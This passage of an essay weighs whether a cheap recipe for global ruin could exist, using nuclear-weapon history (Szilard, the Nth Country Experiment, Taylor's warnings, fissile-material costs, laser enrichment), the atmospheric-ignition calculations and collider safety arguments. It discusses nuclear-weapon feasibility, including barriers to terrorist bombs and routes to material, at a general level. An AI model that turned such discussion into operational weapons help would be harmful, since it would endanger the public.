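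However, Deutsch's principle also implies that if physics allows a recipe for ruin, people with the right knowledge could carry it out. The principle doesn't guarantee that physics allows a defence, or that people will find one in time. In his 2024 essay, Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people have invented. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be to suppress the science that led to it. He regards such a recipe as logically possible but implausible.

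Nielsen notes in the same essay that violence between people has fallen over the past four centuries, even though science gave individuals much more power. He thinks growing cooperation, empathy and shared norms may have outweighed the added danger, so the harm one person can effectively do has sometimes risen and sometimes fallen but has never grown explosively. If so, the flat trend that Hanson and Kelly point to is partly the result of people's efforts, and it will last only as long as those efforts continue.

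### Responding in time

The ozone layer is the standard example of that achievement. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators and spray cans because they seemed harmless. The Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), an interview with two people central to the response, describes how scientists discovered the danger. James Lovelock found that CFCs were abundant in the lower atmosphere. The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina then studied what became of them, and warned in 1974 that they would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which led to CFCs being phased out almost everywhere.

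Nielsen thinks the best reply to his own position is that people mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear, and that this has usually worked. Asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change have been hard to handle this way, but he says existing institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of other innovations. For example, the first commercial jet, the de Havilland Comet, suffered a series of fatal crashes in the 1950s, and the company strengthened the cabin. By Nielsen's account, airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in fifty years.

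Nielsen objects that the method depends on threats arriving slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the warning, and the world could wait that long because the damage built up gradually. The teenager Nielsen imagines would need only a month to follow a recipe for ruin. Defences against new threats often require a coordinated response from all of society, and Nielsen says in his 2026 talk that such responses move at the speed of institutions, not technology. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization found a similar delay in modern armies, which took about 20 years after introducing a new weapon to work out how to fight with it. That delay stayed roughly constant even as invention sped up.

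The ozone layer was also easier to protect because nobody was trying to destroy it, and companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals and stay in business. A treaty that works on manufacturers who would rather obey the law won't stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Learning from accidents also requires that society survive the first one, as it does a plane crash. Still, most technologies do have smaller failures that serve as warnings, and Nielsen says that without superintelligence he would have considerable faith in human ingenuity to respond to problems as they arise. So he disagrees with the optimists largely about how fast dangerous discoveries will come.

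### What a clean record can prove

A flat trend is good evidence against a steadily growing danger. If individuals were gradually gaining the power to kill everyone, there should by now have been lone attackers who killed 10,000 people, and later some who killed 100,000, but Kelly found none.

It counts for much less against a sudden jump. A chart of explosive power per pound drawn in 1938 would have shown centuries of slow improvement, and nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from it. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization warned in 1964 against assuming that some law of nature applies to all weapons, because the record contains several discontinuities. The organization listed 18 major advances in lethality, from the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC to the atomic bomb, none of which was a recipe for ruin.

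A simple calculation shows how little a run of 18 can prove. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea how common an event is, puts the chance that the next such advance is a recipe at

(0 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 5 per cent

By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one recipe among the next 18 is 18/37, or about 49 per cent. These figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Armies want weapons that win wars, so their inventions are a poor sample of everything that could be invented. Anyone who starts with good reasons to think recipes are very rare will also get much lower numbers, but the clean record alone doesn't provide those reasons.

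A further difficulty is that survivors can only observe their own survival. Imagine 1,000 planets, 900 of which discover a recipe for ruin and perish. Historians on the other 100 will all find that no such disaster has ever happened on their planet, and so would historians on 1,000 planets where no recipe exists. Historians therefore can't tell from their own planet's survival which kind of universe they live in.

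Survivorship bias applies in full only to disasters that leave no survivors. A catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of people, Bostrom's threshold, would leave about 6.8 billion alive, so the absence of one from the historical record is real evidence. Survivors can also see failed attempts and smaller disasters. The sceptics' evidence is therefore stronger against the lesser catastrophes that would still meet Bostrom's definition than against a plan that would kill everyone the first time it worked.

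### The urn and the extreme case

Bostrom's image of the urn biases readers towards seeing disaster as inevitable, because anyone who keeps drawing from an urn that contains a black ball will eventually draw it. Bostrom doesn't claim this about civilisation, but readers could easily conclude it from the image.

The urn picture also treats inventions as independent, but some make others less dangerous. In a better version, some white balls would lighten those still in the urn, as advances in medicine have reduced the danger from many diseases. If each invention has a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball and the odds never change, someone is almost certain to draw one eventually. But if each invention also reduces the risk from the next by 1 per cent, the chance of ever drawing one is only about 10 per cent, however long people go on inventing. The revised urn therefore shows that endless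 invention need not end in disaster, but it doesn't show that the world is safe, because inventions can also darken the remaining balls, as Nielsen fears a superintelligence would.

Hanson's last objection concerns policy, and it would hold even if recipes for ruin existed. He worries that very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes may be a bad guide to policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some of these scenarios seem to justify much more government power, while others, such as a tyranny that nobody can remove, seem to justify less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. Hanson adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the response to early fears about nanotechnology. He would rather make governments better at governing in general, so that their actions would bring more benefits and fewer drawbacks.

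## Nuclear weapons as the main precedent

Both sides of the argument cite the atomic bomb, because it is the clearest case of discovering an enormous destructive power that almost nobody had suspected. In 1930 no physicist knew a practical way to release the energy in an atomic nucleus. By August 1945 atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Yet more than eighty years later only nine governments have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one.

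### From "moonshine" to Hiroshima

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, reviewed a quarter of a century of work on turning one element into another. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed A. F., he warned people who hoped to get power from this work that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". He had good reason, because experimenters were firing particles at atoms, most missed, and the equipment used far more energy than the few hits released. In 1907 Rutherford had been on the other side of a similar dispute, when the physicist Lord Kelvin read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and still refused to believe that atoms could change into other atoms.

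The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper the next day. It annoyed him so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron, an uncharged particle found in most nuclei, could break open a nucleus, and that nucleus then released more than one neutron, the process would sustain itself. Szilard saw the military use at once, but he didn't know which element would work.

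For several years nobody else knew either, although experiments had already produced the evidence. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi's team in Italy had been splitting uranium atoms since 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation that year, without proof, and her paper had little influence. The German chemist Otto Hahn didn't discover fission, the splitting of a nucleus, until December 1938. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad that he hadn't begun searching for a chain reaction while he was in Britain, because Germany might then have got the bomb first.

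In 1945, when the atomic bomb was nearly finished, Admiral Leahy still didn't believe it would work. He had specialised in gunnery and once run the navy's Bureau of Ordnance. He later blamed his mistake on his long experience with explosives, according to a passage reproduced by Quotewise, an online collection of quotations.

Expert doubt is good evidence when the experts understand the relevant mechanism. The physicists of 1945 understood how the bomb worked, so anyone choosing between them and Leahy should have trusted them. Hardly anyone understood the mechanism in 1933, and a person choosing between Rutherford and Szilard would have picked Rutherford, who knew more nuclear physics than anyone, and would have been wrong.

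### How fast the idea spread

Ord knows of only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who had thought of a neutron chain reaction before fission was discovered. News of fission became public in January 1939, and within about a week Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California had each independently thought of a chain reaction. Szilard had meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

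He then began a campaign for secrecy, which partly worked. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a case study by Katja Grace, credits him with keeping many sensitive results out of print and encouraging other scientists to do the same. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back his work. Niels Bohr objected because he thought world progress depended on open science. Joliot-Curie refused, and in April 1939 his team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later the *New York Times* wrote about the possibility of huge explosions, and on the same day German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Grace concludes that the French paper led several great powers to start weapons programmes.

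Even successful secrecy gave information away. Soviet scientists worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists stopped appearing in journals. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the project, then removed one revealing sentence before the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and found the deleted sentence. By then Hiroshima had shown everyone the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible. Before that, governments had hesitated to spend a fortune on something that might never work.

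So secrecy caused little delay once fission was public. The long delay before that came from ignorance, which ended because of one experiment by a chemist who wasn't looking for a weapon.

### What made the bomb hard

The idea spread within months, but the United States needed six and a half years to turn it into a weapon. The main obstacle was getting fissile material. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the explosive reaction, and ordinary chemistry can't separate it from the rest because the forms are chemically identical. The alternative, plutonium, is so scarce in nature that people have to make it in reactors and extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

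The Manhattan Project, the American programme, spent most of its budget on making the material for its bombs. By Ord's figures, about 60 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge, where workers enriched uranium, and 20 per cent to Hanford, where they made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent. At its peak the project employed almost one in every thousand people in the United States. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about half a million worked on it at some point.

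Ord points out that these shares understate how hard the science was, because scientists were cheap to hire but very scarce. He distinguishes "insight", which lets a few talented people make sudden progress, from "grind", the steady work that takes money and labour. A written recipe for ruin can supply all the insight, but the person who follows it must still do the grind. The bomb has stayed out of private hands because so much of the work is grind, a barrier that would not exist for a plan that was nearly all insight.

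### The price of a kiloton

It is natural to assume that bombs are expensive because they release so much energy. Nielsen checked this with a short calculation and found the answer surprising. A kiloton, the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, is about 4.2 trillion joules, and a kilowatt-hour of electricity is 3.6 million joules:

4.2 × 10¹² / 3.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 million kilowatt-hours

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy in a kiloton of TNT would cost about $58,000, which Nielsen rounds to roughly $50,000. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, so that much energy would cost less than $900,000 as electricity.

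Modern weapons are cheaper still. Nielsen cites a Brookings Institution estimate that a B83, an American thermonuclear bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research and testing but not operation. That is about $4,100 per kiloton, or $8,000 in 2023 dollars. A bomb can cost less than the same amount of energy bought as electricity because the energy is already stored in the bomb's material, and the builder pays only for the means of releasing it.

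The first bombs cost far more. Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, and Ord puts it at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion per device in 1996 dollars, about a thousand times the price of a B83. By the time American engineers designed the B83, the country had already paid for its reactors, enrichment plants and decades of tests. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts the full cost of the programs at about $5.8 trillion, including projected clean-up costs.

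The low price per kiloton therefore doesn't help Nielsen's teenager, who can't buy a single kiloton for $8,000. But it does undermine one reason for optimism, because it shows that the energy in a bomb is cheap. If destructive energy were expensive, every weapon that destroyed cities would be expensive too, whatever anyone discovered. A nuclear weapon's expense comes from separating one kind of uranium from another or making plutonium, and a different route to mass destruction might not need a step like that.

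### If bombs had been easy to make

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He imagines that in 1933 Szilard realises anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. This doesn't work in reality.

Szilard's first thought is to keep it secret, but other physicists will soon discover it too. He can ask them to stop publishing without telling them why, but most will ignore him. Or he can explain the danger, but then more people will know the secret. As physics advances, an insight that once took a genius comes within reach of any inventive science student.

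He then goes to Einstein, and together they convince President Roosevelt. Suppose the government decides to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. It can't explain the ban in any detail to the courts or the public, because doing so would reveal the recipe. If the ban passes anyway, universities have to close their physics departments, and many physicists lose their work and have time to wonder what was so dangerous. Some of them figure it out. A few tell colleagues to show that they know, and someone who opposes the ban may publish the secret on principle. Employees at the guarded laboratories accidentally reveal information, spies take the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

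The government's remaining option is to take away the ingredients. It can't abolish metal. It can ban glass and seize batteries, but broken glass will lie around for years and some people will have hidden their batteries. After a few cities have been destroyed, voters would probably accept even these measures. In Bostrom's more hopeful version, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens still destroy many cities. Survivors leave the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the police may immediately execute anyone found with forbidden materials.

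In the worse version, society breaks into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. The wars end only when nobody can build a bomb any more. But people remember how to build one, so the danger returns as soon as their descendants can make sheet glass and generators. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

Bostrom's story is persuasive about secrecy because much of it happened. Szilard faced the dilemma, one colleague refused him, and spies carried the secrets to Moscow. The story is less convincing about the government, which Bostrom imagines trying to suppress the discovery. As he says, the real government was warned about a terrible weapon and set out to build it as quickly as possible.

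The American government was also slow to act. Physics World credits the letter that Einstein signed in August 1939 with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, but Grace found that the committee set up in response doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration. According to Ord, the American effort stalled for about three years under a badly run committee. Its head had filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists, which the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant discovered when he flew over to ask why nobody had replied. If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, an administration like that might have done nothing for the first few years and then spent the next few stockpiling them.

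The literal version of the story was also never very likely, because its ingredients were so common. Nineteenth-century inventors passed currents through all sorts of metals inside glass, so if an everyday arrangement of these things could explode, one of them would probably have found out by accident. Nielsen points out that chance explores only a tiny share of possible arrangements. That is a good reply for an arrangement that needs great precision, but not for a battery and a window pane. A more demanding process, still simple enough for a small workshop, would have caused many of the same problems, and nobody in 1933 had grounds to rule one out.

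### Three physicists and a library

Some evidence suggests that a real nuclear bomb is already fairly easy to make, apart from obtaining the fissile material. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment. Britain, the Soviet Union and France had followed the United States in building nuclear weapons, and officials wanted to know how easily the next country, the "Nth", could do so. The experiment tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design a credible one from public information.

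Records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified documents, describe how the experiment worked. Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists had to avoid classified information and could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give anything away. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it lasted until April 1967, when Dobson and Selden submitted their design for an imaginary test. They had chosen the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because they found it more interesting.

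Afterwards the two physicists toured government agencies with a briefing in the style of a television news programme. According to a State Department notice for one talk, they had produced a workable design. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks this is much weaker evidence than people suppose. Censors removed nearly everything from the report that would show whether the design worked. In the surviving lines of a critique, two Livermore scientists, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, say that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the young physicists' figures and that the physicists' confidence in the yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein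 adds that American and Soviet designers trust their weapons because they have calibrated their methods against many test explosions, which a beginner can't do. He guesses that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, though he allows that three more experienced physicists with engineering skills might have done better.

When he wrote this, he could find no sign in the summary report that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work. The records released in 2025 contain some evidence that others did. Frank introduced the briefings by saying that the experiment had succeeded, and the State Department notice also described it as a success. However, Frank had helped to run the project, and the author of the notice was probably repeating what he or she had heard at a briefing, so neither is an independent check. It seems more likely than not that the design would have produced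 a nuclear explosion of some size.

It is unclear how far this generalises. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey much less than people imagined, because so much of weapons work is skill learned by doing. But the three had one great advantage over the scientists of the 1940s, because they knew that a bomb was possible.

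The report's cost estimates are more informative than its verdict. The major expense was producing the plutonium. The plants would cost about $60 million to build, more than half a billion dollars in today's money, and another $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Producing the plutonium was therefore beyond any small group, even though three people could design the weapon from library sources.

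### Ted Taylor's warning

Theodore Taylor had been one of America's best designers of nuclear weapons, and by the 1970s he was afraid that terrorists would build one. In *The Curve of Binding Energy*, John McPhee describes visiting the World Trade Center with Taylor and discussing how a small bomb might bring it down. Taylor told McPhee that he knew of one method "so simple that I just don't want to describe it".

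Taylor thought people were wrong to judge a terrorist's bomb by military standards. The Livermore physicists had to produce a yield that would matter in a war, but a terrorist could do terrible damage with a bomb that armies would consider a failure. This answers part of Wellerstein's criticism, since a crude device needn't perform as predicted. Wellerstein replies that terrorists with such modest aims wouldn't attempt a design as complicated as the one at Livermore, so we can learn little about them from the experiment either way.

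Nielsen draws a different lesson from the book. He reports that Taylor's remarks led at least two people, including the physicist Peter Zimmerman, to work out plausible designs. Taylor had left out the details, but a competent reader who hears from an expert that a simple method exists knows it is worth looking for. Nielsen compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name is enough to summon it.

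In 2006 Zimmerman and the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis estimated what a terrorist bomb would cost. The Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) gives their total as about $5.4 million, including staff, equipment, a remote ranch and the uranium. That is about 540 times what Nielsen's teenager has, but many criminal organisations could afford it. However, the estimate assumes that a buyer with enough money can get enriched uranium, which is the point in dispute.

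Other experts doubt that the rest would be easy even then. Wellerstein stresses that a design on paper is far from a finished device, which the builders must shape and assemble without killing themselves. The political scientist John Mueller argues that research and construction could cost more than terrorists are willing to spend. Al-Qaeda reportedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for work on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. Selden himself thought that a terrorist group could succeed if it were "really technically savvy" and well resourced.

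Taylor and his critics disagree less than it seems. His simple method required a supply of plutonium, and his critics accept that a good team with enough material might build a crude bomb. Nearly all of them would agree that a group without the material can't build a nuclear bomb, however good its design.

### How firm the barrier is in 2026

In February 2026 Nielsen wrote that fissile material was still the bottleneck and that the nuclear powers kept it "somewhat well controlled". A group that wanted some would have to steal it or make it.

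Stealing the material for a bomb would be quicker than producing it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that governments aren't diverting civilian material to weapons, but they don't guard it. Each country protects its own stocks, and the military stocks of the nuclear powers are largely outside the inspection system. Since the early 1990s, police have several times seized stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium, generally in amounts far too small for a bomb. That is only moderately reassuring, because we know only about the thieves who were caught. It is more reassuring that no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon in that time, although groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted one.

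Making the material is much harder, but it has become a good deal easier since 1945. Wartime engineers in three countries tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work, and according to Ord they were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. The improvements were relatively minor and used existing engineering techniques. So Oak Ridge was enormously expensive partly because of the physics of uranium and partly because nobody had yet found a better method.

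On Ord's figures, separating uranium cost about $18 billion (60 per cent of $30 billion). If that cost had fallen in line with efficiency, it would now be about $360 million, which is still 36,000 times the teenager's budget. Closing that gap would take nearly three more improvements as large as the centrifuge.

One candidate is laser enrichment, which uses precisely tuned light to separate one form of uranium from the other. A laser plant might be smaller and easier to hide than a centrifuge plant. Bostrom's list of research that a responsible scientist should avoid starts with laser separation, ahead of biological weapons. Others see it as a cheaper way to make reactor fuel, and Global Laser Enrichment has been developing it for that purpose in the United States. So far it has been a project for well-funded specialists, and it could make secret programmes easier for governments long before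 it helped an individual.

The material barrier therefore looks strong against a lone attacker and weaker against a rich organisation with inside help or state backing. It also depends on people continuing to guard the stocks and on nobody finding a radically cheaper way to produce the material.

### What the precedent supports

For people who think the world is vulnerable, the most useful fact about nuclear weapons is that the idea of a bomb was in print before physicists knew how hard one would be to build. They learned in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, but for some time afterwards they couldn't tell whether it would take an ordinary laboratory's resources or more than any country had. If an ordinary laboratory had been enough, nobody could have withdrawn the idea. More generally, a civilisation that explores in this way learns how dangerous a discovery is only after making it.

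Sceptics can reply that nuclear weapons have spread less than almost anyone expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Public information was probably good enough for a crude design soon afterwards, but there are still only nine nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons are the most powerful weapons anyone has built, and for eight decades only governments have had them, because knowing how they work isn't enough to build one. Anyone who argues that a dangerous idea becomes a catastrophe as soon as it leaks has to explain this case.

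But one example can't show how often a new destructive power will come with such a barrier, and the barrier doesn't follow from any general law. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, the common form, so its share has been falling since the Earth formed. Their half-lives of about 0.7 and 4.5 billion years imply that uranium-235 made up roughly 23 per cent of the uranium on the newborn Earth, compared with 0.7 per cent today. Physicists on a much younger planet would have mined uranium that was already partly enriched, so the most expensive step of the Manhattan Project would have cost them far less.

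## Whether physics can rule such a plan out

Nuclear bombs have stayed out of private hands because of the properties of uranium and plutonium, and another weapon might not face the same obstacle. A general law of physics that stopped any small, cheap device from harming the whole world would be far more reassuring. Nielsen considers the obvious candidate, conservation of energy, and rejects it. The argument is that a device can't release more energy than it holds, and destroying the world would surely take an enormous amount.

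### The energy objection

If "destroy the entire world" means blowing the planet apart, the objection succeeds. The pieces have to escape one another's gravity. For a ball of uniform density with mass M and radius R, this takes

E = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. The Earth's mass of 6.0 × 10²⁴ kilograms and radius of 6.4 million metres give about 2.2 × 10³² joules, or as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. If Nielsen's teenager spent the whole $10,000 on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would buy 7.2 × 10¹¹ joules, which is too little by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁰.

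Killing everyone would take far less energy than blowing up the planet. The 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 100,000 people. At that rate, killing 8 billion would take 80,000 such bombs, or 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is more than 40 trillion times less. That much electricity would still cost about $70 billion, so nobody could do it cheaply with blast alone. Poisons need hardly any energy to kill, but somebody would have to get them to 8 billion people.

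Nielsen's variations on the oracle question show where the objection fails. The electron in his Twitter question would have an energy of 10⁶⁰ electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁴¹ joules, which is hundreds of millions of times more than it takes to blow the planet apart. He admitted that this seemed a bit like cheating, so he asked instead whether an easily made, low-energy arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons could destroy the world. Such an arrangement couldn't supply the energy itself, so it would have to start a process that ran on energy or matter already in the world.

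### Processes that spread by themselves

Fire, for example, can release far more energy than a person supplies to start it. A match releases about a thousand joules, while a kilogram of dry wood releases more than 15 million as it burns.

Like an epidemic, such a process spreads if each event causes, on average, more than one further event of the same kind. If the average is k, one event leads to kⁿ events in the nth round. With k = 2, the 33rd round has 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. With k = 1.1, it takes 240 rounds to pass 8 billion. With k = 0.9, the process dies out after about ten events in total, since 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Whether k is slightly above or slightly below one therefore matters much more than how many events start the process.

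A process can spread across the whole world only if k stays above one everywhere. A forest fire stops at a wide river because burning trees on one bank don't ignite trees on the other. A worldwide process needs a supply of fuel or raw material that covers the world without large gaps. The air, the oceans and living things could provide such a supply.

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut invented such a process for the oceans in *Cat's Cradle*. His ice-nine is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine, so one crystal could freeze the sea. Nielsen likes the example because the process needs no large source of energy. The crystal only rearranges water into another form with similar energy.

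Physics does limit how fast ice-nine could spread, because freezing gives off heat. Ordinary water gives off enough to warm the same mass of liquid by about 80 degrees Celsius. If ice-nine gave off as much and melted at 46 degrees, its melting point in the novel, a patch of cold sea would warm to that temperature when roughly half of it had frozen. The rest could freeze only as the heat escaped, which would slow the disaster but not prevent it.

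Something a little like this happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when the air contained only traces of oxygen. Some cyanobacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen as waste. They multiplied using sunlight, and over many millions of years their descendants changed the whole planet's atmosphere. Nielsen thinks it very likely that the oxygen poisoned other organisms and caused a mass extinction, though microbes that old left few fossils, so the number of species that died is uncertain. Because the atmosphere did change, no law of physics can forbid a few cells from transforming a planet. Physicists therefore can't use the conservation of energy to rule out all such plans, and have to examine each proposed process separately.

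### Setting fire to the air

Physicists have examined one such process thoroughly. In 1942 Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released by that fusion might then make nitrogen in the neighbouring air fuse too, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Hans Bethe estimated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Oppenheimer consulted Arthur Compton, an expert on radiation, and they concluded that only further experiments could confirm Bethe's estimate. Compton later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945,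 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report the following year. For the burning to spread, fusion has to produce energy faster than the hot air loses it. The main loss is through electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and give it off as X-rays. Air at these temperatures is transparent to X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen. The three physicists compared the two rates:

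safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

The burning dies out as long as this is above one.

Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided with enough energy, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of an especially energetic one. Even so, the energy losses always exceeded the gains, by a factor of thousands at lower temperatures. This safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

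The true margin would have been wider than 1.6, because that figure left out the energy lost when electrons collide with light. The figure also applied only at a temperature that no bomb could produce in enough air. The physicists estimated that a ball of air 57 metres in radius would have to get that hot, because in a smaller ball the particles carrying the energy would escape before they could heat the rest. A nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. On their assumption that at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, the 1945 bomb was too weak by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

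The report still left open the distant possibility that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way. It also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Other physicists did that work. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reactions, without telling its experimenters what the measurements were for. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear, the director of the Livermore laboratory reported new calculations to the government. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated 375-megaton explosion in air that was far more reactive than real air.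 The reactions added less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion before they stopped.

Batzel also gave a simpler reason the air can't burn. Even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, most of the energy would turn into radiation, and the temperature would settle below about 17 million degrees, far too cool to ignite the surrounding air. He called a self-sustaining reaction in the air or sea "completely impossible". Livermore designed nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in this answer, but two of its physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published the full analysis in 1979. *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* concludes that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion under any circumstances.

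The conclusion depends on what the Earth is made of. Weaver and Wood calculated that the oceans could burn if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a 20-million-megaton explosion in them. That explosion would be 400,000 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested, so the plan wouldn't be cheap even on a planet with such oceans.

### What Castle Bravo adds

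The Castle Bravo test is the best reason not to trust such calculations too easily. Its designers overlooked a reaction that turned lithium-7 into tritium, a fusion fuel, and the unexpected part of the yield alone equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Nielsen is glad that physicists were wrong about lithium rather than nitrogen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers understood the underlying theory, but their model of the explosion was too narrow.

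Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, an error of a factor of 2.5. If Teller and his colleagues had underestimated the energy from burning air by that factor, the losses would no longer have exceeded the gains at the worst temperature. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Bravo designers were trying to predict the true yield and could err in either direction, whereas the 1946 physicists deliberately overstated the danger. For air to ignite, they would also have had to be wrong about the temperature a bomb could produce. Still, overstating every known reaction doesn't help if a dangerous one has been missed. Measurements and independent calculations have made such an omission much less likely for air, and anyone assessing a new process would need the same kind of evidence.

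### What cosmic rays have already tested

Particle accelerators raised a harder problem, because physicists build them to explore conditions that existing theory may not describe. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York, smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, public alarm grew after the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned, apparently as an afterthought, that such a machine might produce strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A dangerous one would convert every nucleus it absorbed into more strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth. Wilczek thought this implausible and later helped write the official safety review.

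People also feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. Another fear was that, if empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough collision could start a bubble of more stable vacuum that would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The usual reply to all three fears is that nature has already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting planets, stars and one another for billions of years. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, cite an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10¹¹. If none of the natural collisions set off a vacuum collapse, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most around

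2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

For strangelets, they used the Moon as evidence, because it has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Energetic iron nuclei strike iron on its surface about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, and have done so about 10²⁸ times in its history without destroying it.

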